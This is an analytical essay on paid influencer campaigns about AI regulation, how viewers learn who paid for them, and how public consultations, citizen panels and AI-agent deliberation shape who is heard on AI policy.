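Janet Oganah best shows how a programme like this might change who hears about AI policy. She was born in Kenya, has lived most of her adult life in London, and posts on TikTok as JatGPT, mainly about AI and jobs. Her audience is about 70% women and includes people from the African diaspora, the United States, the United Kingdom and East Africa. She told the newspaper that many people may be starting to feel the effects of AI "but in a completely different way" from people in San Francisco. Her focus on jobs probably helps, since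 messages about jobs ranked first in the Seismic Foundation's test.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that lawmakers get 1,000 letters about AI, 300 of them from women. If Oganah's viewers sent another 100, 70 of them from women, the women's share would rise from 30% to about 34%. Raising it to 40% would take about 333 letters from her viewers, assuming the same proportion came from women. One creator could therefore visibly change the women's share of a small number of letters, but a campaign that already gets tens of thousands would need many creators like her.

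Oganah's audience is also spread over several countries, so a call to action written for an American channel would be useless to many of her viewers unless somebody adapts it. A viewer in Nairobi can't usefully write to an American senator, and a viewer in London needs an MP's address.

Frame's published results don't cover viewers' sex, age, occupation or earlier interest in AI. There is also no follow-up on what Oganah's viewers did. The case for her as a new messenger relies on who her followers are. That is a good start, but nobody has shown that the followers who watched her AI videos were typical of the rest.

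### The second cohort

Frame ran again from September 7 to November 15, 2026, with 14 fellows, for ten weeks instead of eight. *Meet the Fellows* lists people with much more media experience, including a former CNBC correspondent, a BBC and CNN video journalist, and the founder of a business channel with over a million subscribers. Frame also considered applicants' past involvement with AI safety. These fellows may well make better videos, but the selection seems less likely to bring in someone who has never thought about AI safety.

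Six of the 14 fellows were due to work with an existing organisation during the programme. One was to translate research for the Center for AI Safety, and another, an investigative journalist, was to make videos with the Midas Project, a watchdog that investigates AI companies. Frame calls this the "Amplifier" track and offers to help organisations "amplify" their messages. This is a reasonable service for nonprofits that struggle to make engaging videos, but it makes the fellow more like a press officer, and viewers should know when a fellow is working with an organisation.

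The first cohort had a weaker version of the same problem. About 60% of the fellows later got money or contracts from groups such as the Future of Life Institute (FLI), ControlAI and the Seismic Foundation. Creators who know where their next grant will come from can be influenced by the funder's views without being given a script. Most of the fellows probably wanted to say these things anyway.

### The Future of Life Institute's two programmes

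FLI funds creators directly through a digital media accelerator, launched in 2025 with a planned budget of $100,000 a month. Some videos that AI safety groups have backed cover how fast AI is improving, or cases in which existing systems behaved unexpectedly, without discussing extinction.

FLI's advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, is much bigger. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced in February that the campaign could spend up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The ads praise the hands that "carve, shape, teach and care" and barely mention technology. Hardin also quotes Megan Garcia, who sued an AI chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide.

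As part of FLI's case for the campaign, Hardin wrote that everyday Americans' perspective was missing from the 2026 election debate and promised to publicise their stories. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a Chinese essay on who is producing anxiety about AI, describes how a public relations firm called People First recruited construction workers, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans to make videos for the campaign. The recruits didn't need a minimum number of followers. They followed a common framework, revised their drafts, and were paid 10 to 15 working days after posting.

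A teacher who makes such a video is a new voice in the sense that she isn't a lobbyist or a researcher, but FLI's contractor chose her for being a teacher and shaped what she says. A lawmaker who wanted to know what teachers think about AI would learn more from a poll of teachers, or from an unprompted letter from one.

The campaign asks fairly little of everyone else. Visitors to the Future of Life Institute's *Protect what's human* page can sign up for action alerts and tell their family and friends. The alerts could later lead people to write letters.

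### Build American AI

The best-documented payments on the industry's side come from Build American AI. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes it as an offshoot of Leading the Future, the super PAC that spent heavily against Alex Bores. Build American AI planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by spring 2026 to promote federal AI rules in place of state ones. As a nonprofit, it can keep its donors secret.

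The super PAC, Leading the Future, has to disclose its donors, so more is known about its money. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave it $25 million, and that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. Leading the Future says it had $140 million in contributions and commitments by April.

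How much of this pays for creators is unknown, but WIRED's *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers*, a May 2026 investigation by Taylor Lorenz, found marketing agencies offering $5,000 for a single TikTok video. At that price, FLI's monthly budget for creators would buy 20 videos, and the 260 pieces from Frame's first cohort would have cost $1.3 million.

In the first of the campaign's two phases, lifestyle creators praised American AI in general terms. Melissa Strahle, who has 1.4 million Instagram followers, posed in front of an American flag and said that AI lets her focus on what matters most. The second phase was about China, and creators got sample lines about Chinese AI taking their children's data and American jobs, ending with "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!"

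Lorenz learned of the campaign when SM4, the agency running it, invited her to take part. Several other creators confirmed receiving similar offers. Josh Murphy, an ecologist with over 130,000 followers, didn't reply to his offer. He said he wasn't necessarily against AI, but that it felt wrong to mix generic praise for it with aggressive messages about China.

According to the WIRED excerpts in The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), the first phase sought out left-leaning women who post about family and lifestyle. Build American AI then wanted to add left-leaning political commentators, business figures and male lifestyle creators. Choosing lifestyle creators was clever, given how well they did in the experiment by Chmel and colleagues. The approach is also the same as Frame's, since Strahle's followers are probably about as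 unlikely as Oganah's to seek out a debate on AI regulation.

Build American AI has also tried to show that ordinary people support it. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on ads to collect most of its list of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Each sign-up cost roughly a dollar and took about 20 to 24 ad views. Those numbers are better than ControlAI's, but leaving contact details takes much less commitment than writing to a senator. People also may not have known what they were joining. One ad read "Congress must act now", while the group's template letter asked legislators to remove unnecessary regulations.

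The industry has its own creator fellowship. Andreessen and Horowitz's investment firm, a16z, uses its *Fellowships* page to advertise eight weeks in San Francisco for "storytellers shaping how technology narratives spread through culture".

### What the law requires, and what viewers were told

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising in the United States, expects anyone paid for an endorsement to disclose that clearly and noticeably. If a creator praises a shampoo and adds the word "ad", viewers can guess that the shampoo company paid, but they can't tell from the same label who paid for a video praising American AI. It is also unclear how far the commission's powers extend beyond commercial advertising to messages about policy. Election law requires many political ads to name their sponsor, but it generally doesn't cover a nonprofit's video that mentions no candidate.

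Strahle labelled her post as an advertisement without naming Build American AI, as did two other creators Lorenz found, Megan Linke and Uche Madson. They may well have met their legal duty, but their followers couldn't tell that the money came from a group with ties to AI investors.

Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, traced shortened links in posts on X to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays creators for clicks or sign-ups. More than 80 influencers had probably been paid to promote articles on AI, and most didn't disclose it, though one post named Build American AI. Most of the articles defended the industry or the Trump administration's position on selling chips to China. Three urged caution about AI, so the firm's customers may not all have been on the same side.

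The evidence is circumstantial, though a tracking link containing the firm's name is fairly strong. Model Republic is connected to the Midas Project, the watchdog that took in a Frame fellow. That connection is a reason to check Model Republic's work, which is easier to do because it published the data.

In June 2026, Build American AI admitted that one of its outside vendors had run several anonymous accounts on X, which the Midas Project and Lorenz had exposed. Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry, reports that another investigation found Build American AI paying a contractor that used AI "journalists" against the industry's critics. Leading the Future replied that it hadn't known about the AI "journalist" platform and didn't use it.

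A viewer who sees only the word "ad" can't tell who is paying, and even insiders disagree. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his work. OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that the company had given any money.

Nobody seems to have examined the posts of Frame fellows or FLI's creators in the same way, so the lack of a scandal doesn't prove that every post was properly labeled. Frame publishes its fellows' backgrounds and FLI announced its campaign, which makes their money easier to trace than Build American AI's. But someone who sees a fellow's video on TikTok won't have read Frame's announcement.

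### Sabine Hossenfelder's offer

On September 5, 2026, the German physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder published a video titled *I Was Offered Money to Tell You AI Will Kill Us* (Worrall, 2026), about an offer from the other side of the AI debate. According to Huxiu, a lobbying group that wouldn't reveal its funder offered her a large sum to warn that AI was about to destroy humanity. The group had already written a script that specified the papers she would cite, the warnings she would repeat and even the fear she should show on camera, and it left her little room to change anything. She refused. She also said that people pay for both pessimistic and optimistic messages about AI, and that most of these deals never become public.

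Hossenfelder did not name the sponsor, so her account can't fairly count against FLI, ControlAI or any other group. It is weaker evidence than WIRED's investigation, in which Lorenz named the agency and the client and found other creators who had received the same offer. But Hossenfelder had little obvious reason to invent an offer she turned down. A script that gives a physicist no say over which papers to cite is also worse than anything reported about Frame.

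### The charge of manufactured opinion

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's poor opinion of AI. Fortune (2026) reports that he has also repeatedly accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that suits it. Sacks has a stake in this because he launched his own AI super PAC. But critics of the industry make a similar charge. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, describes a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories of rogue AI win press coverage and impress investors, and that the greater threat is environmental.

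These critics conflate two claims that need different evidence. One is that paid messages created the public's worry about AI, which is hard to reconcile with the polls. Concern about AI was almost as high in June 2025, before Frame or Protect What's Human existed, as a year later. Existential risk, the subject of the most alarming videos, came last in Seismic's ranking. The safety campaigns may have raised concern while the industry's campaigns lowered it, but nobody has shown that either had an effect.

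The industry's behaviour in the midterms also suggests that the discontent has causes other than videos about extinction. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two main AI super PAC networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores, and then avoided most contested races in the general election. Observers told Sledge that the groups had underestimated public anger about data centres and jobs.

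The other claim is that AI companies are behind the warnings. Alexander (2026) gives three replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. First, experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 10% or more. Second, company leaders were worried before they had companies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei took part in a long debate about the danger in 2013, when he didn't work in technology. Third, Alexander thinks such a plot would be an "incredibly dumb" business strategy.

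The first two replies are convincing about sincerity. Alexander helped write AI 2027 and is hardly neutral, but anyone can check a survey and a dated transcript. The replies don't settle who benefits, though. Amodei could have sincerely feared AI in 2013 and still be running a company in 2026 that would gain from rules its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The replies also don't apply to scripted videos, because a sponsor can believe every word of a script and still hide who wrote it.

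Anthropic's money does support one side in politics. Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, the super PAC network that opposes Leading the Future. Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that it not spend the money on elections, though the gift could still free up other money for that purpose. But these donations went to political groups, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic paid for Frame or for FLI's creators.

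### Polarisation and closeness to the companies

Merve Hickok's complaint about polarisation and the neglect of civil rights does not depend on whether sponsors are honest. She thinks policymakers now either embrace AI safety or, like the Trump administration, push back against it. Frame's topic rule partly answers her complaint, because it would allow a fellow to cover biased hiring software. The second cohort also included a professor of AI ethics who studies democratic backsliding. It is unclear whether the groups that offer follow-on funding would pay for videos on these subjects.

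Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, rejects the idea that safety advocates are raising the alarm to help AI companies. He worries instead that many of them are "too cozy" with the companies and reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt them. Two of the movement's most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. Creators also depend on the companies for material, and speakers at Frame's closing event recommended looking for video ideas in the companies' research papers. But the criticism fits FLI and ControlAI poorly, since both have campaigned for a prohibition on superintelligence, which would stop Anthropic's work along with everyone else's.

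OpenAI's Chris Lehane and other industry insiders have made a graver accusation, blaming "doomer" rhetoric for a Molotov cocktail attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One case can't show that the rhetoric caused the attack, but the attack is a good reason for creators who talk about extinction to give viewers something lawful and specific to do about the risk.

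To show that his viewers hear more than ControlAI's side, Hank Green pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with Senator Bernie Sanders, critics of AI hype and a co-author of the same book. This is a good answer for people who follow Green closely, but a weaker one for someone who watched only the sponsored SciShow episode, because the interviews were on a different channel.

### Three tests for either side

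Because people are tempted to excuse tactics their own side uses, it helps to ask the same three questions about any paid message on AI: who controlled the content, whether viewers could tell who paid, and whether the audience would have heard the argument anyway.

| Case | Could viewers tell who paid? | Who controlled the content? | Would the audience have heard it anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame's first cohort | Frame is open about the programme, but nobody has checked individual posts | The fellows, within the 60% rule | Probably not in Oganah's case, unknown for most others |
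| Protect What's Human creators | FLI announced the campaign, but nobody has checked individual posts | People First set a common framework, according to Huxiu | Unknown |
| Build American AI's lifestyle creators | No, the posts WIRED describes were labelled only as ads | The campaign supplied sample lines | Probably not |
| The offer to Hossenfelder | The lobbying group wouldn't tell even her | The lobbying group, almost entirely | Quite possibly, since she covers science |

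Build American AI does badly on the first test and well on the third, which is awkward for anyone who judges outreach by whether it reaches new people. A mother who follows Strahle for family content and hears about AI policy there for the first time has less to compare the message with than a regular reader of Transformer, so disclosure matters most where outreach is best at finding new audiences.

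All three answers would be easy to improve. Creators could name the sponsor aloud in the video, since a label is easy to miss. Sponsors could publish the brief they send creators, including any sample lines, and state whether they can reject a finished video. For the third test, before the first paid post, creators could ask their followers whether they had heard the argument and whether they had ever contacted a lawmaker. Oganah already knows the share of women in her audience, presumably from TikTok's figures. Frame could collect the same figures from all 25 fellows and publish them.

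## Government consultations: who comments and whether they are heard

People who want to influence an AI rule can also reply when a government asks for comments. Governments often publish the replies with the sender's name or organisation, so researchers know more about commenters than about the people who use ControlAI's form or watch a Frame fellow's videos.

### From notice to decision

Fan and Yao (2026) explain in *Who Gets Heeded* that after an American agency publishes a proposed rule and takes comments, it must consider them before issuing the final rule. If someone sues, a court can check whether the agency disregarded the comments. Courts also expect agencies to answer significant comments, so a final rule usually comes with a long explanation.

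In an invented example, a draft rule gives hospitals 24 hours to report serious errors by AI systems. A ward manager comments that her staff often need three days to find out whether the software or a person made the mistake. The official who reads this could:

- change the deadline to 72 hours
- solve the problem differently, for instance with a short report after 24 hours and a full one later
- keep the deadline and explain why
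- group the comment with 40 similar ones and answer them all at once

A comment that says only that AI is dangerous is much less useful to officials, even if 1,000 people send it, because a consultation isn't a vote.

Many consultations on AI are less formal than this. In a request for information, an agency asks for views before it has drafted anything, so commenters have no text to correct. The agency generally doesn't have to respond to their comments.

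### Three calls for comment on AI

Aaronson and Moreno compared three consultations on AI. In February 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for comments on AI models that anyone can download and modify. Australia consulted on responsible AI in June 2023, and Colombia consulted on a draft roadmap for ethical AI in January 2024.

| | United States | Australia | Colombia |
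|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 326 | 510, of which 447 are public | 73 |
| Time to reply | About five weeks | About nine weeks | Just over a week |
| Individuals | 241 (74%) | 161 (36%) | 1 (1%) |
| Companies and trade associations | 39 (12%) | 136 (30%) | 18 (25%) |
| Universities and research groups | 25 (8%) | 66 (15%) | 42 (58%) |

Australia's percentages are shares of the public comments. Colombia's count of one individual is misleading, because its consultation form was designed for individuals and asked them which sector they worked in. A lecturer who replied as a private citizen would probably appear under universities.

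In the American consultation, 74% of respondents were individuals, but that figure doesn't show how many were newcomers, because nobody asked whether they had commented before. Aaronson and Moreno describe the respondents as insiders with a stake in the question, and an individual can also be an insider, as a software engineer who follows every new model might be. About a third of the individuals were anonymous, and some of those gave only an occupation, such as "artist" or "systems engineer".

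None of the three governments did much to publicise its call for comments. An NTIA official announced the American one at Washington think tanks, and the agency published a formal notice with nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, of which most respondents answered only a few. Colombia released its draft two days before the consultation opened, didn't include it in the call, and posted about the call on social media five days before the deadline. One respondent complained that the draft was hard to find.

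Australia made more effort, holding a virtual town hall for 345 people and 11 roundtables for another 204 as well as taking written comments. It hasn't published who attended. The consultation coincided with an official report on Robodebt, a government scheme that had used algorithms to demand money unlawfully from people on welfare. That scandal may have prompted some of the 510 replies.

The governments also differed in what they did with the replies. An American official said the NTIA had "listened to concerns", but the agency's report doesn't show how any comment influenced it. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the deadline. The ministry said comments had improved the roadmap, but its structure and content were largely unchanged. Australia published a response that matched concerns to planned measures and addressed particular submissions, including one from an anonymous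 individual. It also set up a temporary expert group, which ran until September 2024.

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three was responsive, and place them all around the "consult" level of the IAP2 spectrum. That seems harsh on Australia, where a commenter could at least find out what the government thought of the main arguments. But a temporary advisory group is a small result, and it doesn't bind any AI company.

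### Does industry dominate?

Two studies from November 2026 cover many more consultations. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined the evidence in 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. It investigated whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match, a problem known as information capture.

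Comments from universities, civil society groups and government bodies had more than twice as many citations as comments of the same length from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which mostly cited websites. Many commenters cited their own organisation's work, but businesses were no more likely to do so than others. Thirty-eight organisations, including universities and charities as well as companies, accounted for 55% of these self-citations.

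These results complicate the view that industry dominates, but they don't refute it. A company can describe tests of its own product without citing anything. Trade associations, which often speak for companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did, so companies may submit some of their evidence through them. Companies can also lobby in private, as the British records of ministers' meetings suggest. Tran and colleagues didn't measure whether any of the evidence changed a regulator's mind.

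The 2,664 comments also don't represent everyone who wrote in. Tran and colleagues started with 13,698 comments and excluded 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, because earlier research suggested that such comments rarely contain much substance. Individuals wrote at least 8,327 of the excluded comments, or 61% of the original total. Businesses are the largest group among the remaining comments, with 709, but only because the length cutoff removed most comments from individuals.

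The second study, *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), is much broader. The researchers collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 American agencies between 2016 and 2026, on subjects from health care to fishing. The Federal Communications Commission received nearly three-quarters of them, including about 25 million on one 2017 proposal about internet regulation. To keep mass campaigns from dominating the results, the researchers grouped near-identical comments and analysed one from each group. They used language models to classify the comments and had people check samples of the labels.

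Concerns differed by group. Economic costs and jobs were the main concern in 63% of arguments from industry, and legal questions were the main concern in 67% of those from law firms. Labour unions most often raised safety (39%). Individuals' concerns were more varied, with 35% about the environment, 20% about health and 12% about fairness. A consultation without individuals or unions would therefore miss some of these subjects.

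Spangher and colleagues also dispute the view that public comments are mostly of poor quality. They labelled about 30% of comments, and nearly one in ten of those from individuals, as technical, for example because the comment addressed a particular clause or cited a law. But a comment can be useful without being technical. The ward manager's remark about needing three days, for example, cites nothing and would fit in two sentences. Tran and colleagues would have excluded it for its length, so their study can't show whether short comments are poor.

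The two teams disagree about information capture. Spangher and colleagues think their data confirm it, because industry and law firms focus on the economic and legal arguments that agencies must address. But this shows only that these groups know which arguments to use. To show capture, researchers would also need evidence that the arguments succeeded because of who made them.

### Whether comments change the rules

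Agencies use some comments. In the replies that Spangher and colleagues analysed, agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. Agencies took up the wording of 11% of the comments linked to provisions they changed, and 26% of those linked to entirely new provisions.

Those last two percentages include only comments that a program had linked to the final text. The program found about 494,000 links for 13.6 million separate claims, so at most one claim in 27 had a link. It must have missed some links, but the 26% is still not the chance that someone who sends in a comment will see their words in the rule.

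Fan and Yao studied 36 rulemakings by the Environmental Protection Agency. They split each draft into separate obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty, and checked which ones changed. The agency revised 69% of the obligations that at least five people had commented on, compared with 51.5% of the rest. But this could be because controversial rules attract more comments and also get more revisions. When obligations were compared within the same rulemaking, the difference could have been due to chance. Most of the revised obligations had attracted no comments.

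Whether people supported or opposed an obligation also made little difference to whether the agency revised it. The agency revised 68% of obligations with at least one supporter and 62% of those with at least one opponent, which is hard to explain if officials simply count votes. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former officials at the agency, in which respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

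Fan and Yao conclude that much of the inequality arises before an official reads anything, because some people are better able to find the clause that affects them, understand it and object to it. Creators of explainers could help by telling viewers which clause to read and what kind of experience would help an official judge it. This would probably help them more than just asking for as many comments as possible.

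### The AI Action Plan

In the largest of these AI consultations, the White House asked what should be in its AI Action Plan, a list of policies for keeping the United States ahead in AI. It accepted comments from February 6 to March 15, 2025. The law firm Mintz (2025) reported 8,755 comments a few days later. The federal research office NITRD published the official count of 10,068, which excludes duplicates and irrelevant submissions.

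*AI in every home*, an analysis by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counts about 755 comments from companies, nonprofits, academics and other organisations. Individuals sent the rest, more than nine in ten of the total, and nearly all of them were worried that AI companies were training models on copyrighted work.

The plan came out in July and didn't mention copyright. It included several things that many organisations had asked for, such as training for workers, more electricity for data centres and cooperation between government and industry. It left out a federal privacy law and limits on high-risk uses of AI, which organisations had also asked for. *Whose Voice Counts* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) also compared the comments with the plan. According to an AI-generated summary on PulseAugur, it found that the plan mainly reflected the private sector's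 priorities.

Someone in the White House may well have read the individuals' comments and disagreed. In his speech announcing the plan, President Trump said copyright enforcement shouldn't go too far. But a request for information doesn't oblige the government to give reasons, so the commenters couldn't tell from the plan whether anyone had considered their argument.

The best-documented push to comment came from the creative industries. In *Copyright Protection Guardrails Against OpenAI and Google*, a joint statement to the consultation, actors, writers, musicians and other entertainment workers asked the government to uphold copyright law. Tran and colleagues reproduce two nearly identical letters, one from an animation artist and the other from a small-business owner with clients in the entertainment industry. Both begin "I am an everyday American". The letters don't name the consultation,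 but they attack OpenAI and Google over the same issue, so they probably belong to the same campaign or a related one. At least one artist, Boucher, directs readers to an Axios news article about the call.

There is less evidence of involvement by AI safety groups. *Request for Information for a new US AI Action Plan (OSTP RFI)* (2025), a post on LessWrong, suggested that commenting was worth the small effort, even with an administration that wanted less oversight. It also warned of strict format rules, including a 15-page limit and a required statement approving publication. One individual, Davis (2025), asked for a well-funded AI Safety Institute and cited a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers. The comment shows an interest in AI safety, but not what prompted Davis to write it.

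The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, described its submission in *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI*. The center's newsletter covered the request for information only after the deadline. No public count exists of comments prompted by newsletters, podcasts or videos about AI safety, but there were probably few compared with the thousands about copyright.

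Individuals had shown similar priorities in an earlier NTIA consultation on AI accountability. Imbue's *The need for trust* analysed about 1,200 individual comments and found many more worries about jobs and copyright than about uncontrollable systems. The Seismic Foundation's message test had a similar result.

The copyright campaign probably brought in thousands of people who don't work on AI policy, as AI safety groups hope to do. It helped that artists already had unions and associations, could describe a loss of their own, and knew what they wanted. When the White House asked for comments on AI again later in 2025, The Trichordist's *Artist Rights Are Innovation, Too!* (2025) told readers that they needed no legal training and should write about their own experience. An AI safety newsletter could easily give the same advice before a comment deadline.

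But the campaign also made the comments a poor guide to what Americans in general think. The same thing happened in Britain after a consultation on copyright and AI. TechRadar's *The UK government gets it spectacularly wrong on AI* claimed in the rest of its headline that just 3% of the public agreed with the government. The figure was 3% of the people who chose to reply, after months of campaigning by writers, musicians and artists. A poll might also have found that most people disagreed with the government, but the consultation can't show how large that majority would be.

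### Twenty thousand emails about water heaters

A large number of comments can mislead even more when people didn't send them. In the summer of 2025, the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, considered rules to phase out gas water heaters and furnaces. It received more than 20,000 messages against them through CiviClick, a platform that offers AI-generated messages for advocacy campaigns. The agency's board then rejected the rules seven to five.

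Staff had noticed oddities in the emails. According to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*, one thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule the agency had written. Several came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. Staff wrote to 172 of the supposed senders, and five replied. Two confirmed sending a message, and three knew nothing about it.

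Five replies are too few to show that three-fifths of all the messages, or 12,000, were false. Even if the five were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They weren't random, because someone who discovers that a stranger has used their name has more reason to reply. Some people may also have clicked on a form and forgotten about it.

Government Technology reports that CiviClick's chief executive said the campaign had contacted more than half a million people. That would be one message for every 25 people contacted, which is possible for a campaign with ready-made text. According to Planning Magazine, the agency never established that AI had written the comments.

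The campaign's organiser, Matt Klink, nevertheless claimed in a sponsored interview that CiviClick had made "the ultimate difference". Klink had an interest in saying so, but sources in the agency also told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had affected the board's decision. Wilkins adds in *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative* that an item on the agency's agenda usually gets no more than a handful of comments. Tran and colleagues cite research showing that mass campaigns have little measurable influence on federal rules, but a local board may react differently to 20,000 emails.

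The case concerned air quality, but the same tools would work on a consultation about AI. CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate AI* (2026) mentions similar allegations against CiviClick in a dispute over gas infrastructure in North Carolina.

The agency is considering a system to verify that commenters are human. A simple version would email each person a link and count the comment only if they clicked it. This would prevent most comments submitted under someone else's name, but it would exclude comments from some real people who never open the email. It wouldn't show whether the remaining commenters were homeowners, landlords or employees of a gas company, so the agency would have to ask them.

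### AI as a writing aid

AI can also help people who want to comment. In *Whose Voice Counts* (2026), which shares its title with the study of the Action Plan, Arsenault and Kreps had people draft public comments with and without a language model. Participants found writing much easier with the model. Arsenault and Kreps warn that such tools could worsen existing inequalities, which might happen if the people who already comment are the first to use them.

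Using a chatbot may also remove what makes a comment valuable. When Spangher and colleagues had language models comment on real proposals, only 5% of one model's arguments opposed the proposal, compared with 30% of people's. Personal experience appeared in 0.8% of the model's arguments and 5.8% of people's. For most of the models tested, agreement was also lowest with labour unions. Newer models may do better, as might people who tell the model about their own experience. But a shop assistant who asks a chatbot for "a comment on this rule" could easily send officials a weaker version of an argument that a trade association has already made.

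### Choosing people by lot

An organiser can avoid much of the self-selection in an open call by choosing the participants. In an invented example, a government wants a panel of 100 people to advise it on AI in hiring. It writes to 20,000 randomly chosen households, and 800 people volunteer. Of these, 480 (60%) have a degree, compared with 35% of all adults. The government then draws 35 names by lot from the graduates and 65 from the other volunteers.

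A volunteer without a degree has about a 20% chance of a seat, and a graduate about 7%. The education quota behind this difference corrects for graduates' greater willingness to volunteer. The organiser can set similar quotas for sex, age, region, income or how worried people are about AI.

Quotas can't correct for everything. Only 4% of the households produced a volunteer, and those volunteers probably care more about politics than their neighbours do. Pay and childcare would bring in some of the people who didn't volunteer. The organiser also chooses the experts who brief the panel, so even a perfectly representative panel could hear only one side.

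A panel is much more representative than an open call but includes far fewer people. Most of its members would probably never have answered a notice in the Federal Register. But it would have room for very few artists, however many felt that AI threatened their living, and it might include nobody who knew that a 24-hour deadline wouldn't work on a hospital ward. A government could use an open call to find such problems and then ask a panel to weigh them.

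A video about AI can't get its viewers onto a panel, because the organiser picks the members. It could help the members understand the subject, but only if people on both sides of the question accepted it as fair, which would be hard if it ended in a call to action.

### Sending an AI agent instead

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a cheaper way to gather views. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent interviews a person about a policy and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. Another AI writes a draft after each round. Someone who works nights could give one interview and be represented in many discussions they had no time to attend.

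At first, the agents wrote policies in ordinary language, but they agreed almost immediately. To create disagreement, the researchers had them divide a budget among four priorities instead. They measured a person's influence by how close the final budget came to the one that person wanted. To calculate the score, they added up the four differences, halved the total and subtracted it from 100. For example, if you wanted 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the group settled on 25% for each, the differences would add up to 40 points and you would score 80.

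The researchers then ran nearly 6,000 discussions with simulated people. Agents had more influence if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, asked for specific numbers or spoke later. Influence also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5 had more than the other four, and Mistral Large had less. In a public consultation, people who could afford a better model or knew how to instruct it might therefore get more of what they wanted. An organiser could reduce this problem by giving everyone the same model and word limit, and by varying the agents' speaking order.

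The researchers also tested the process on 746 real people. Participants preferred it to giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone, but most would rather have joined the discussion themselves. The process closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between those two options and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. Even in the direct discussion, each person talked only to AI agents, so the experiment can't show how the process compares with a citizens' panel, where people have to listen to each other.

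Agents alone don't change who is represented in a consultation. If anyone could sign up for one, the first to do so would probably be people who already liked AI, and a copyright campaign could send 9,000 agents as easily as 9,000 letters. If the organiser chose people by lottery, agents could make a much larger panel affordable. Simulated people are more tempting to misuse. Anthis and colleagues gave theirs a realistic mix of ages, sexes and occupations for their tests, and a government could do the same, then claim to have heard from a cross-section of the country when nobody had taken part. The researchers recommend using agents to amplify what people say, not to replace them.

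## Three surges of participation: a petition, a resignation and local votes

Very few people respond when a government asks for comments on AI, but Americans have reacted to AI in large numbers at least three times since the spring of 2025. More than 60,000 people signed a petition against a federal ban on state AI laws. A researcher's post about his resignation from Anthropic got more than 150 million views. In November 2026, voters in dozens of towns restricted data centres, which house the computers that AI runs on.

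### Agreement without priority

Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, argues that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue isn't yet extremely important to them. If it were, and governments knew it, he thinks politicians would act, because they fear public opinion, and especially blame for a disaster they were warned about.

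Wiblin thinks the American government could easily stop a race to superintelligence, but only if AI risk were the country's first priority, or perhaps its second or third. Only a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligence, and they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines, which come from a handful of factories and sit in enormous buildings at known locations.

The first half of the argument fits American polls, although their wording, "too fast", is milder than "dangerously fast". The second half is about salience, which Wiblin expects future AI incidents to raise suddenly. He also asks readers to talk to friends and family, because people take cues from those they trust, and suggests videos to send them, including an episode of Ezra Klein's show.

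None of the three cases has a measure of how important AI was to people before and after. The order of events can rule out some explanations, but it can't show that earlier events caused later ones.

### The petition against a ban on state AI laws

On May 22, 2025, the House of Representatives narrowly passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. By June 17, more than 60,000 people had signed a petition asking the Senate to remove the ban, according to Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* (2025). ControlAI took about 14 months to get half as many people to write to lawmakers, which takes a bit more effort than signing a petition.

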